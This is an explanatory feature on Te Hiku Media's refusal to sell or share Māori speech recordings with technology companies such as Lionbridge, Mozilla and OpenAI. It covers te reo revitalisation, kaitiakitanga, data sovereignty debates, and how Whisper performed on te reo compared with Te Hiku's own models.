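# Keoni Mahelona on refusing to sell or share Māori speech data with technology companies

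## Te Hiku Media and the recordings it holds

Keoni Mahelona is the chief technology officer of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Te Hiku began as a radio station and now also builds speech technology for te reo Māori, the Māori language. That work needs recordings of people speaking, and Te Hiku has thousands of hours of them. Mahelona and the chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, have refused outside requests for Māori recordings, including a 2018 offer of money from Lionbridge, an American translation company. They argue that companies would turn the recordings into products and sell the language back to Māori.

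Mahelona is a Native Hawaiian from Anahola, on Kauaʻi, and first came to New Zealand as a Fulbright Scholar, according to the research centre Te Pūnaha Matatini's profile of him, *Keoni Mahelona*. Jones belongs to Te Aupōuri and Ngāi Takoto, two iwi (tribes) of the Far North. The Charities Register dates his appointment as chief executive to March 2012. He also chairs the national Māori radio network, according to the biography accompanying his conference keynote, *What I Learned Driving Around My Aunties* (2024).

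Te Hiku Media belongs collectively to five iwi (Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu), not to either man. It is a registered charity and dates from 10 December 1990. It set out its own history in a 2022 journal article, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* ("living language transmitted intergenerationally").

### Why recordings of te reo matter

At the start of the twentieth century most Māori spoke only Māori, according to *Language decline, 1900 to 1970s*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. Schools had been working against the language for a generation by then. The Native Schools Act of 1867 did not ban te reo but gave schools a reason to teach English if they wanted government money, Vini Olsen-Reeder, a Māori studies scholar, told the broadcaster TVNZ. Many accounts say that the act did ban the language from the classroom, and The Spinoff, a New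 Zealand news site, repeated this claim in 2025.

Sir James Henare remembered a teacher sending him into the bush to cut a length of supplejack vine, which the school then used to beat him for speaking te reo in its grounds. Another teacher advised him that he would need English to earn a living. NZHistory's *Decline and revival* records both incidents.

Until the 1930s, many families spoke te reo at home and on the marae (the community's meeting ground), and used English at school and with employers. Then Māori moved to the cities in large numbers, and parents stopped passing the language on. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the fullest press account of Te Hiku, says the share of Māori who spoke te reo fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. The 90% figure may not apply to the whole population, because a government timeline from Te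 Tai gives it as the share of Māori schoolchildren who were native speakers in 1913. By 1960 about one in four Māori spoke te reo, according to *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

In the 1970s Māori campaigners began to push for the revival of te reo, the Māori language. They marched for it to have equal status with English, and they set up immersion schools for small children and classes for adults. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, agreed that te reo was a taonga, a treasure. Parliament made it an official language the next year, and in 1990 the government started to fund iwi radio stations that would broadcast in it. Te Hiku was one of these, and by 2021 there were 21. As of 2024 about 71,000 people spoke te reo fluently or with high proficiency and 190,000 could hold a conversation,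 according to *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a paper by Duncan, Leoni and other Te Hiku staff.

Most of today's speakers learned te reo through schools and courses, and courses tend to teach one standard version, although the older language varied from iwi to iwi. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Far North, where native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) becomes *hakarongo*. The people who grew up speaking this way, with little English around them, are now very old or dead, so learners who want to hear them need recordings.

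### The archive, and a place to put it

Te Hiku holds two bodies of recordings, which accounts of its work often treat as one. The older is its archive of what the station broadcast from 1990 onwards and what its staff recorded, first on tape and later also on video, at community meetings and the openings of ancestral houses. One programme, *Te Hāora o te Reo*, consisted of interviews with elders. Its purpose was to get their way of speaking on air, so the subject hardly mattered. Jones has said that interviewers asked about every river, plant and beach. His grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century, is among those recorded.

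The size of the archive depends on what is counted. Mahelona's workshop slides, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), list about 1,600 older recordings on VHS, digital video and cassette. They separately list 3,500 hours of audio that had accumulated on Te Hiku's online platform since November 2014, partially labelled by language, speaker and topic. The ITU article describes those 3,500 hours as native-speaker audio, which looks like a mistake. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, from NVIDIA, the chip maker whose software Te Hiku uses, gives about 1,000 hours of native speakers, alongside newer material from second-language learners and bilingual Māori.

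Much of Te Hiku Media's archive was still on cassettes in boxes in May 2013, when elders and other native speakers met at Mahimaru Marae and decided that Te Hiku should go digital. They wanted their people to be able to hear the recordings online. Radio alone was not enough, because 84% of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North.

Using YouTube or Facebook would have been cheap, but Jones and Mahelona ruled them out because of their terms of use. Anyone who uploads a recording to a Google service gives Google the right to make derivative works from it, and *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* points out that this may include training a machine learning model which Google then sells through its cloud business. On that reading, an elder's interview on YouTube could become part of a commercial speech product without anyone asking the elder or the iwi. A more everyday objection was that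 the big platforms can cut off a live stream when their software detects copyrighted music, even if the radio station has a licence to play it.

Te Hiku built its own site. Mahelona led the project, and the site opened in 2014 as Te Whare Kōrero, the house of speech. The other iwi broadcasters joined in 2021 through an app of the same name, and each controls its own material and who can access it.

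Te Hiku has its own platform but does not own all the machines behind it. In his practical advice to other indigenous groups, Mahelona recommended paid cloud storage or local servers and warned against "free" services such as YouTube, Facebook and SoundCloud. His example of software for gathering and labelling recordings ran on Amazon's cloud. Renting space from Amazon while keeping data away from Google is consistent if the objection is to the licence that users must grant a free service in exchange for hosting. Te Hiku pays its host and keeps the rights. It still depends on an American company for some of its infrastructure, though it trains its models on processors in its own building in Kaitaia.

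### Ten days of reading aloud

The second body of recordings exists because nobody had time to transcribe the first. In 2016 Jones set out to interview native speakers in their nineties and to put a transcript beside each video, so that learners could look up words as they listened. Mahelona said in Mozilla's 2023 podcast *Lend Me Your Voice* that an hour of interview takes at least three hours to transcribe. At that rate, transcribing the 1,000 hours of native speech would take one person almost a year and a half of full-time work, not including checking, and few people know te reo well enough to do it.

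Mahelona's answer was speech recognition, software that turns spoken words into text. A speech recognition model learns from thousands of short recordings, each paired with an exact transcript. Researchers call such a collection of language data a corpus. Te Hiku had plenty of audio but very few transcripts, and making more required the same scarce experts whose work the software was meant to take over.

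Jones, Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan, the chief operating officer, got around this by recording people reading written sentences aloud, so nobody had to transcribe the recordings. Many beginners and intermediate learners could read te reo aloud even though they would have struggled to pick out the same words in an interview. The team chose sentences that together covered the full range of sounds in the language.

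Elders were the first to record, reading phrases at the station, but the model needed many more voices, including children and second-language learners. The public could contribute through a website, koreromaori.com, where visitors read a sentence aloud, played the recording back, saved it and got another sentence. They could also listen to other people's recordings and give the pronunciation a thumbs up or down, and te reo experts checked recordings too. Collins (2018), in *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori*, reported 400 new users but only one hour of recordings on 24 February 2018, days after the launch on Facebook. Mahelona thought he needed about 200 hours.

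Te Hiku collected the recordings through a contest, offering $5,000 to the Māori community group that submitted the most. It contacted every group it could find, from performing arts troupes to canoe-racing teams. Within ten days, roughly 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, totalling about 310 hours. The average was 80 sentences per person, at between five and six seconds each, but contributions varied widely, and one educator, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases.

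The corpus kept growing after the contest. By 2022 Mahelona put it at 505 hours, of which reviewers had listened to 148. He reported that 17% was "poor", for reasons such as incorrect pronunciation.

Te Hiku used these recordings to train a model with DeepSpeech, an open-source system from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The Pulitzer Center reports 86% accuracy for this first model. The abstract of a Te Hiku talk, University of Cambridge's *Kōrero Māori*, gives the result as a word error rate of 14%, which is the same thing the other way round. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words in the transcript, divided by the number of words the person actually said:

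word error rate = (wrong + missing + added) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone says these ten words, "the old people went down to the river to fish", and the software writes "the old people want down to river to fish today". One word is wrong ("want"), one is missing (the second "the") and one is added ("today"). Three errors in ten words is an error rate of 30%. At 14%, the first model made about one error in every seven words, which is a usable draft for a human to correct. Te Hiku used it to speed up the transcription of the archive.

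The 14% figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Te Hiku later built a harder test from natural speech, with elders telling stories and people talking over one another. Duncan and colleagues give the first version an error rate of 27% on that test, roughly what one would expect from a model trained on people reading single sentences off a screen. They also say the model was trained on nearly 400 hours of speech, more than the contest produced, presumably because people kept recording afterwards. The read-aloud recordings gave Te Hiku a working model without having to wait for expert transcribers, but to do better on the elders' speech, its language experts still had to transcribe archive audio by hand. By 2024 the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours, some of it English, and the error rate on the harder test had dropped to 10%.

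### What Te Hiku promised the speakers

People also had reasons besides the prize to take part. Komene told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had offered to look after the recordings as kaitiaki, or guardians, and had assured people that "you still own your audio". In its recording app, *Kōrero Māori*, Te Hiku Media tells contributors that everything they record falls under the Kaitiakitanga License, its own terms for the use of its data, and that it will look after the recordings for the good of te reo.

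Kaitiakitanga means guardianship, the duty to look after something on behalf of the people it belongs to. It comes from *tiaki*, to guard or care for. New Zealanders often meet the word in environmental law, where it concerns land and water, but the idea is broader. Merata Kawharu, a scholar whom Te Hiku cites, describes it as a set of relationships that includes ancestors as well as the living. In caring for recordings, Te Hiku treats the speaker, their genealogy and their relationship with the station as part of what it has to look after. It says that any benefit from the data must go back to the people who supplied it. A guardian can use the recordings or refuse a request for them, but selling them for its own gain would mean acting as an owner, which Te Hiku says it is not.

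Māori data sovereignty is the related principle that Māori should govern data from or about them. Tahu Kukutai, who co-founded the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, traces the wish for it to the colonial censuses, in which British officials counted the tribes to see how well assimilation was going. In its charter, the network calls data a living taonga, the word the Tribunal had used for the language itself, and asks for Māori involvement in running data repositories and support for Māori digital businesses. The aim is therefore not to lock everything away. Te Hiku's article warns against that, because a community that hides its knowledge from outsiders may end up hiding it from its own children.

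The two halves of the promise are in some tension, because "You still own your audio" is about an individual and kaitiakitanga is about a people. They are fairly compatible for the 2018 corpus, since each reader knew that the recordings would train a computer. But many of the speakers in the archive died before anyone at Te Hiku had thought of speech recognition. Jones got permission from the local iwi to put the tapes online, and Duncan and colleagues write that the elders gave Te Hiku the task of building language tools. Te Hiku can still ask the 2018 readers about a new use, but for the elders who have died it can only ask their iwi.

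## The refusals of 2018: Lionbridge and Mozilla

In April 2018, before Lionbridge made its offer, Mahelona warned that companies could profit from what indigenous people know. He was speaking in Auckland at Kiwa Nuanua, a technology summit for Pacific people, according to RNZ's *Warning for Pacific people over indigenous data use* (2018). He also complained that non-indigenous firms design and sell many of the tools that indigenous people need for their work. He said these firms have different values, and gave the example of how software should treat material about people who have died.

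### What Lionbridge asked for

Four months later he had an example to cite, when Lionbridge was offering te reo speakers US$45 an hour to record their voices for a speech recognition project on behalf of a client it did not name. Te Hiku published a rejection and a video, and on 27 August 1News reported the dispute nationally in *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational's forays* (2018).

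Later accounts differ on the details. Mozilla's 2023 podcast says the offers ranged from $45 to $90 an hour and went to speakers of indigenous languages, not only te reo. ITU says an unnamed US translation company approached academics as well as speakers and wanted the recordings for real-time translation. That use is compatible with a speech recognition project, because software can translate speech by first turning it into text.

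In all three of these accounts the company wanted recordings from individual speakers, and the two that mention money describe pay by the hour. Gazibara, however, writes in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that big technology companies approached Te Hiku to buy the rights to its data, and Mathias (2022) writes in *Inside the fight for Māori data sovereignty* that Te Hiku had to fend off corporations that wanted access to its corpus. These summaries may describe other requests, since around a dozen followed Lionbridge's. Jones said in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that Te Hiku had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

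Te Hiku could refuse to share its own recordings with a company, but it could not stop a speaker in Auckland from reading sentences to Lionbridge for US$45. It could only argue against this in public.

The sums were small for a company. If the rate was for an hour of finished audio, the 310 hours that Te Hiku collected in its contest would have cost between US$14,000 and US$28,000. The average contributor, who recorded about seven and a half minutes, would have earned between six and eleven dollars. So a company that deals with speakers one at a time can build a valuable corpus without offering any of them enough money to be worth negotiating over. Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan researcher who works with Mozilla on Kiswahili speech data, told the Pulitzer Center that the industry treats one voice as worthless until somebody combines it with many others.

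Lionbridge defended the project in an email to 1News. The company wrote that technology often ignored minority languages and that its work would help secure the future of te reo. It added that it was completely against cultural appropriation. Jones replied that he doubted Lionbridge knew much about Māori principles or cared about them. Mahelona called the project "the icing on the cake of colonisation".

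Lionbridge had a point about the neglect of te reo. Te Hiku had started collecting recordings because no usable speech recognition for the language existed. But the email, as 1News reported it, left out who would own the resulting software, what it would cost and whether Māori would have any say in it.

Te Hiku's team called the request for voice recordings "indigenous data theft", according to ITU. Theft is an odd word for an offer to pay willing people for their time. It makes sense only if the speakers had no right to sell their recordings on their own, which is a much larger claim than saying Te Hiku may withhold its archive.

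Mahelona says Te Hiku will neither sell its own data nor give it away for research. He and Jones apply much the same rule inside the organisation, where data scientists who join from outside the community have to ask before they try something out. Jones told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had let some go because they "just want access to our data".

### Selling the language back

The argument behind these refusals starts with the suppression of te reo. Māori then revived the language and recorded it, many of them without pay. A company now acquires the recordings cheaply and turns them into a product. Māori pay to use the product, while someone else keeps the profit and decides how it works.

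Jones put it in the best-known words when he said that companies "want to sell our language back to us as a service". Mahelona made the same argument in a joint talk with him in March 2021. McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* (2021) records Mahelona saying that colonisers had stolen the language through generations of abuse, and that it was not right for them to "turn around and sell it back to us".

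Taken literally, "back" is a stretch, because Lionbridge is American and the schools that beat people for speaking te reo were New Zealand's. Mahelona reasons that nations which tried to wipe out indigenous languages are now home to corporations that profit from them. This fits his own language, Hawaiian, better than it fits te reo. But his argument doesn't depend on that link. It is unfair for a company to pay little for something that others rescued with great effort and then charge them for it, even if the company's home country had no part in suppressing the language.

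Many language tools are free, so it is also not obvious how Māori would pay. Mahelona gave two answers in Mozilla's *Keoni Mahelona on promoting Indigenous communities*, an interview from after October 2023. He said Microsoft and Google make hundreds of millions selling services to schools and government in New Zealand, so a good Māori corpus would be valuable to them. Māori pay for those services as taxpayers. His other answer was advertising. Google's translations are free, but they keep people on Google, where it can show them adverts.

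Mahelona's complaint is about accuracy as well as money. He told Mozilla's podcast that people treat the output of Google's and Microsoft's translation tools as completely accurate when it isn't. Learners may copy a bad translation that a fluent speaker would notice. Te reo has many more learners than fluent speakers, so a consistent mistake in a popular tool could plausibly change how people use the language. This seems to me the strongest part of the case, because it would hold even if the company charged nothing for its tools.

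Both men compare data with land. When the Pulitzer Center asked about Duolingo, the language-learning app, Mahelona said that selling Māori their language was "just like taking our land and selling it back to us". He told Mozilla's podcast that data was about all that colonisers had left to take.

The comparison with taking land is inexact because a company that copies a recording leaves the owner with the original, and Māori can still speak te reo. But they can lose the chance to build and fund their own tools. Siminyu told the podcast that investors in Africa ask start-ups why they should fund Kiswahili software when a big company's model already includes Kiswahili, a question they can ask even if that model handles the language badly.

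Duolingo is also Mahelona's main example of resale. The company had sought Māori data to build lessons it could then market to Māori, according to the Pulitzer Center. Mahelona told Mathias that its Hawaiian course relied on the work of indigenous people without sharing the profits with them. He asked whether there was any better expression of American capitalism than a corporation making money from "the language that was beaten out of our people".

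The Hawaiian course is a less clear example than he suggests, because Hawaiian institutions helped to make it. Kanaeokana, a network of more than 50 Hawaiian culture-based schools and organisations, worked on it with Duolingo and Kamehameha Schools, a Hawaiian educational trust. They brought together specialists from across the islands to write the first lessons. Ka Wai Ola's *ʻŌlelo Hawaiʻi in the Palm of Your Hand* describes the development team as long-time teachers of the language and advocates for it. The platform is free for learners, according to Kamehameha Schools' *Kanaeokana, KS partner with Duolingo to teach ʻŌlelo Hawaiʻi*.

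Te Hiku's own rule seems to allow this. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* reproduces a passage in which Te Hiku writes that it is up to Hawaiians to decide whether their language should be on Duolingo. A large group of Hawaiian educators said yes. Mahelona can still object to how Duolingo divides the money, but then his example is of a community accepting a deal he thinks is bad, not of a company taking the language without asking.

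### Taiuru's objections

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in traditional knowledge and digital sovereignty, made some of the sharpest criticism of Te Hiku's campaign. His blog post *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, a response to Te Hiku's video, asked how anyone could colonise a public language. Campaigners had fought for everyone to share te reo and for schools to teach it. The 2018 budget set aside just under $99 million for broadcasters and language agencies to promote Māori language and culture. Taiuru wrote that no person or iwi owns te reo, and neither do Māori as a whole.

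Taiuru also pointed out that Māori sell te reo themselves. He mentioned an online dictionary that charges its users, and the Māori who coined terms for Android phones and Samsung printers but did not share them. Nobody complained about this, he wrote, until it threatened a Māori-owned business. He also said Te Hiku had a conflict of interest, because it was competing with a larger and richer company to digitise the same language. He praised Te Hiku's work, but thought both organisations were helping the revival.

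Te Hiku can accept that nobody owns te reo and still refuse to hand over recordings. Anyone may learn the language, teach it or write software for it, but a recording contains a particular person's speech, and Te Hiku promised its contributors that it would look after their recordings. New Zealand law makes a similar distinction. Tai Ahu, the chief executive of an iwi trust, explained at a 2019 meeting on Māori data that intellectual property rights do not usually cover knowledge itself, only particular expressions of it. Te Hiku co-hosted the meeting, and Science for Technological Innovation's *Māori Data Futures Hui* (2019) records the talks.

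This answer works for Te Hiku's archive but not for Lionbridge's offer, which concerned recordings that did not exist yet. A speaker who accepted the money would not have broken a promise to anyone. To object to that, Te Hiku also has to argue that Māori have a collective interest in their language that can outweigh one speaker's choice. The Māori data sovereignty principles in The Open University's case study include this idea, stating that collective rights prevail over individual ones in some contexts. They do not establish who represents the collective when Māori disagree, and Taiuru's post is evidence that Māori did disagree.

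Te Hiku has never objected to commerce as such. Its stated position is that only Māori should sell Māori language as a service. A Māori dictionary that charges its users is consistent with that position, although Taiuru could fairly reply that the learner pays either way. Te Hiku's better answer is that it gave Māori developers free access to its language tools, which Mahelona told 1News it was making so that other Māori could create their own apps.

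Free access reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. At the 2019 meeting, Jones and Mahelona said openly that they wanted to secure the economic opportunity in their data. When someone asked who owned it, they distinguished Western ownership from indigenous guardianship, but added that they lived in the Western world and asked how they could secure the benefits without owning the data. Someone who spoke of "our radio station" explained that the average income in the area was $21,000 a year and that people were very protective of potential benefits. A poor region's wish to keep some of the income from its own language is a fairly respectable interest.

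Taiuru had a more basic worry, which applies to Te Hiku as much as to Lionbridge. He opened his post by describing voice recognition of te reo as colonisation and commercialisation, whether Māori or outsiders do it. He retold the story of Māui, who trapped his aunt Hine-Roriki's voice in a calabash, used it to call her wind and refused to give it back. Once someone has recorded a voice, Taiuru wrote, its owner can never recover it or control who uses it. Guardianship can reduce the risk of misuse, but it cannot undo the recording. Taiuru also expected licensed interpreters and native speakers to lose the most from automation.

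By 2023 Taiuru sounded closer to Te Hiku. He told Context that data was "like our land and natural resources" and that indigenous peoples without control of it would be colonised again. But his earlier point about ownership still has supporters. An interviewee in Te Ao Māori News' *Te Wiki o te Reo Māori* (2025) said corporations already have the language and that a language is "not a property right".

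### Mozilla and the case against open data

Mozilla was harder to refuse because it is a non-profit and Te Hiku had built its first speech recognition model with Mozilla's free DeepSpeech software. In 2018 Mozilla asked to add Te Hiku's corpus to Common Voice, its public collection of voice recordings, and Jones declined.

He and Mahelona said at the meeting the following March that it was "not the right thing" to put a big dataset of Māori speech into the public domain. Mozilla's motives made little difference, because anyone could download Common Voice data for any purpose. A corpus that Te Hiku gave to Mozilla would also have been available to Lionbridge, its client and every other company, and none of them would have had to pay even US$45 an hour.

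Te Hiku's wider case against open data is that some people are better able to use it than others. Anyone may download an open dataset, but turning it into a product takes engineers, computers and money. In the licence text that *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* quotes, Te Hiku recognises the importance of open-source technology but says that most indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from it. If Te Hiku released its data openly, the companies with the most resources would probably gain the most.

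Mahelona put this more bluntly in his 2022 slides, which said that in the eighteenth century people took artefacts and put them in museums, and in the twenty-first they take data and put it in Common Voice. He made a similar comparison with national parks, for which governments took land from indigenous people in the name of the public good and claimed to be better at managing it. The comparison is harsh on Common Voice, which relies on volunteers and had asked Te Hiku for its corpus, but it is fairer as a warning that "the public" in "public good" may not include the people who gave something up.

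Te Hiku had promised to guard the recordings for the people whose voices were in them, so it could not give them away as freely as Mozilla had chosen to release its own code. That is the reply to the obvious objection that Te Hiku took free software from Mozilla and gave no data in return. A refusal is also easier to reverse, because Te Hiku could still open the corpus later, but once other people have downloaded a dataset, nobody can get all the copies back.

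DeepSpeech counts against part of Te Hiku's argument, however. A small broadcaster in Kaitaia built a working model with an open-source project, so indigenous groups can benefit from open technology, at least when they have someone like Mahelona. Groups without any software for their language may need open data even more. Siminyu once worked for a Kenyan telecoms company that had to screen messages for incitement during an election year. She expected the job to be easy, then found that no tools existed for Kiswahili or other local languages. She told Mozilla's podcast that with an open dataset, anybody can start building for the language they speak.

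Some Māori also doubted that holding on to data was the best way to protect it. Mānuka Hēnare, who wrote the foreword to the Science for Technological Innovation record, suggested that the more people try to hold on to something, the more they lose it, and that widespread use might be the best defence. He cited Sir Hekenukumai Puhipi, the master navigator and canoe builder who hosted the meeting and protected his knowledge by sharing it. This argument is persuasive for navigation, where knowledge is lost if nobody learns it, but a company can train a model on a speech corpus without anyone there learning te reo.

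Jones and Mahelona seem to have missed that difference at the same meeting. They suggested that Māori gave their recordings a kind of natural protection, since Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) could not understand them without mastering the language. This would hold back a human eavesdropper but do little to stop an engineer, because the corpus pairs each recording with its text, which is all the software needs.

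In 2021 Mozilla began exploring a licence more like Te Hiku's, which would give language communities more control over the data they donate, according to the Pulitzer Center. Siminyu said it would be great to be able to tell contributors that they would have a say in how people used the dataset. By 2023 she was asking whether African groups should share their data only within their own network, so that local start-ups could use it but big technology companies could not.

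## OpenAI's Whisper: a model trained without asking

Te Hiku could refuse Lionbridge and Mozilla because they had to ask for recordings. On 21 September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a free speech recognition model that can transcribe te reo. OpenAI had taken the training data from the web without asking Te Hiku.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built Whisper. The researchers collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had a transcript online, removed transcripts that looked machine-made, cut the audio into 30-second pieces and trained the model to predict the text. They do not say which websites they used. In their acknowledgements they thank "the millions of people who were involved in creating the data".

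### What the 1,381 hours were

Te Hiku's staff say that OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo. The number comes from a chart in which Radford and colleagues divide their data into English transcription (438,218 hours), transcription in other languages (117,113 hours) and translation into English (125,739 hours). The 1,381 hours are in the translation list, and te reo does not appear in the transcription list.

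This follows from how OpenAI sorted its recordings. One program predicted the language of the audio and another the language of the text. OpenAI kept a recording as transcription data if the two languages matched, or as translation data if they differed and the text was in English. It dropped the rest. So the 1,381 hours are recordings with English text whose audio a program classified as te reo.

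The program could be badly wrong. Welsh seemed to have about 9,000 hours of translation data, more than French or Spanish, but the researchers found that most of it was English speech with English captions. They don't mention checking te reo, but its total looks suspicious too. It is higher than the totals for Swedish and Greek, and the same chart lists 1,614 hours of Latin, which also seems too high. Whisper also translates te reo poorly for a language with that much data. It scored 10.2 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, while Indonesian scored 29.1 with fewer hours. This is weak evidence, because Tamil had slightly more hours than te reo and scored only 9.2. Much of the 1,381 hours was probably not te reo, and may have been English spoken by New Zealanders.

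The size of the number matters little to whether OpenAI should have asked, but it matters a lot to what Te Hiku's refusals achieved. In 2018, Te Hiku collected te reo speech paired with te reo text, which it declined to share. OpenAI seems to have found almost no data of this kind, or else its software failed to recognise what it found. Whisper can still write te reo imperfectly, presumably because it learned Māori words from English transcripts and because Māori spelling closely follows pronunciation.

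The table compares error rates for te reo and some other languages. The rates are for large-v2, an improved version of the largest model, on FLEURS, a public test set of recordings of people reading translated sentences aloud.

| Language | Transcribed speech in training (hours) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Te reo Māori | none listed | 38.5% |
| Kiswahili | 5.4 | 39.3% |
| Welsh | 73 | 33.0% |
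| Norwegian | 266 | 9.5% |
| Romanian | 356 | 14.4% |
| Hungarian | 379 | 17.0% |
| Malay | 382 | 8.7% |

Te Hiku's contest produced about 310 hours of speech. If te reo followed the same pattern as the last four languages, giving OpenAI that corpus might have cut Whisper's error rate from 38.5% to between 9% and 17%. This rough estimate suggests that withholding the corpus had a real effect on Whisper's accuracy in te reo.

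### The Papa Reo critique

Mahelona, Gianna Leoni, Suzanne Duncan and Miles Thompson (2023) responded in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, a post on the blog of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. Willison (2023), a software developer, linked to the post that February and picked out its main questions: where OpenAI got its indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make something new from that data and release the result as open source.

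An elder may have agreed to a broadcast, and a broadcaster may have agreed to put it online, but neither agreed that a company could train a model on the recording and let anyone use that model for any purpose.

In the passages that The Open University reproduces, the team also worries that an authoritarian government could fine-tune Whisper (train it further on a smaller set of data) and use it to listen in on indigenous groups. That danger comes from releasing the model without conditions, so it would be the same even if every speaker had consented.

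Whisper is free, so the argument about selling the language back doesn't directly apply to OpenAI, though it may apply to whoever builds on Whisper. Jeff Boudier of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, says in VentureBeat's *How will OpenAI's Whisper model impact AI applications* that a company can set up its own transcription service with Whisper in ten minutes. Outside firms do see a market in te reo. Speak AI's *Māori Transcription*, a 2026 sales page, offers te reo transcripts, though the service may use another model. The complaint against OpenAI itself has to rest on consent, the quality of the transcripts and who controls the model.

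An exchange on Hugging Face showed that control had already been lost. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell asked for a new version of Whisper without te reo in its training data. Another user, Sanchit Gandhi, replied that only OpenAI could make one, because it had released the models but not the data. He suggested a setting that stops Whisper from selecting Māori as its output language. This would work for anyone who chose to use it, but it would not remove what the model had learned or change other people's copies. Mahelona then joined the discussion with a request that OpenAI could meet without retraining anything. He said his team was not asking for the data, but wanted to know what it was, where it came from and how OpenAI obtained it.

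### Te Hiku tries Whisper

Mahelona told Mozilla's podcast that his first reaction to Whisper was to wonder whether there was any point in carrying on. Some of Te Hiku's data scientists tried the model and called it "scarily good", but they were not fluent in te reo. When one of the language experts looked at it, "it was obvious it was absolute trash". Mahelona had described the same problem with translation tools.

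OpenAI's own results support the expert. The largest Whisper model at release had a word error rate of 45.7% on te reo, compared with 4.5% on English.

Te Hiku then fine-tuned Whisper on its own recordings, and the result beat the model it was using at the time. Mahelona put this down partly to the age of that model's technology. According to *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Best of AI's machine-written summary of the post, the fine-tuned version also added punctuation and gave more accurate verbatim transcripts, but for ethical reasons Te Hiku would not use such a model in production.

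Duncan and colleagues write that data sovereignty obliges them to use data collected with proper permission. Fine-tuning builds on what a model learned earlier rather than replacing it, so a Te Hiku service based on Whisper would still have depended on recordings that OpenAI took without asking.

Te Hiku had a better model and chose not to use it, which is good evidence that it means what it says about consent. Instead, it trained a new Māori and English model from scratch, using NVIDIA's software and model design but only its own data. The new model has 120 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1,550 million for the largest Whisper. By 2024, it had reached a 10% error rate on Te Hiku's harder test.

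### A test with four speakers

A weakness of the Whisper figures is that they come from FLEURS, whose sentences were translated from English Wikipedia text into 101 languages. Duncan and colleagues assessed the Māori version as they would a language student's work, and it did badly.

The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which refers to physical or emotional weight. The grammar had beginners' mistakes, and many macrons (the marks over long vowels) were in the wrong place. Māori people came up only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. There seemed to be just four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation, and they did not always read the text as written. In one recording, *hiahia* (to want) became *haehae* (to slash).

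Such slips matter because the test compares a model's output with the written sentence. A model that correctly transcribed *haehae* would be marked wrong, while an output of *hiahia* would be marked right. Whisper's 38.5% is therefore only an approximate measure of how well it handles te reo, and could be too high or too low.

Te Taumata, the harder test that Te Hiku made from natural speech, has 37 speakers and more than three times as many different words as FLEURS. The part Te Hiku considers most important consists of four native speakers born before 1930. As Te Hiku's model got better at recognizing their speech, its results on FLEURS got worse. A company that used FLEURS to guide its work on te reo could therefore improve its scores while its model got worse at recognizing the speech that Te Hiku most wants to preserve.

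Te Taumata leans towards the speech of the Far North, as Duncan and colleagues acknowledge, and it comes from the same archive as much of Te Hiku's training data, which probably favours Te Hiku's model. Te Hiku keeps it private to protect the community's control over it, so outsiders can't check the results, and a company that wanted to measure how badly its model handled elders' speech would have to build its own test. Here the refusal to share disadvantages Māori, because many of them will use the companies' tools regardless.

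### Can companies catch up without Te Hiku's data?

In the 2023 podcast, Mahelona said that Te Hiku was "absolutely now in competition" with technology companies. He thought a handful of people with little money had shown that they could do better for te reo. He worried that the companies would one day catch up, which he said they could do only with more Māori language data.

Whisper's results support him up to a point. Across languages, Radford and colleagues found that the error rate halves each time the amount of transcribed speech grows sixteenfold:

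error rate ∝ hours^(−1/4)

Going from 40% to 10% means halving twice, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 times as much speech. That is a serious obstacle for a language with few speakers and few transcripts.

OpenAI cut Whisper's error rate on te reo from 45.7% to 38.5% without new recordings, by training large-v2 for longer and making some technical changes. Model size also helped, as the smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 94.5% with the same data. Someone also fine-tuned the 244-million-parameter version on the public FLEURS recordings, which didn't require Te Hiku's permission. Hugging Face's *Whisper Small Maori* gives the resulting error rate as 30.5%, compared with the 59.5% OpenAI measured before fine-tuning. The two figures may have been scored differently, and there were so few speakers that the model had probably heard the test voices in training.

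Other models first learn the sounds of speech from raw audio, then learn to transcribe from a small set of transcripts. Radford and colleagues note that researchers had already scaled this approach up to a million hours of audio, and that it helped most where transcribed data was scarce. The approach still requires recordings of te reo, so a weaker form of Mahelona's claim holds. But the recordings can be ordinary broadcasts, which are much easier to find online than the careful transcripts Te Hiku spent years making.

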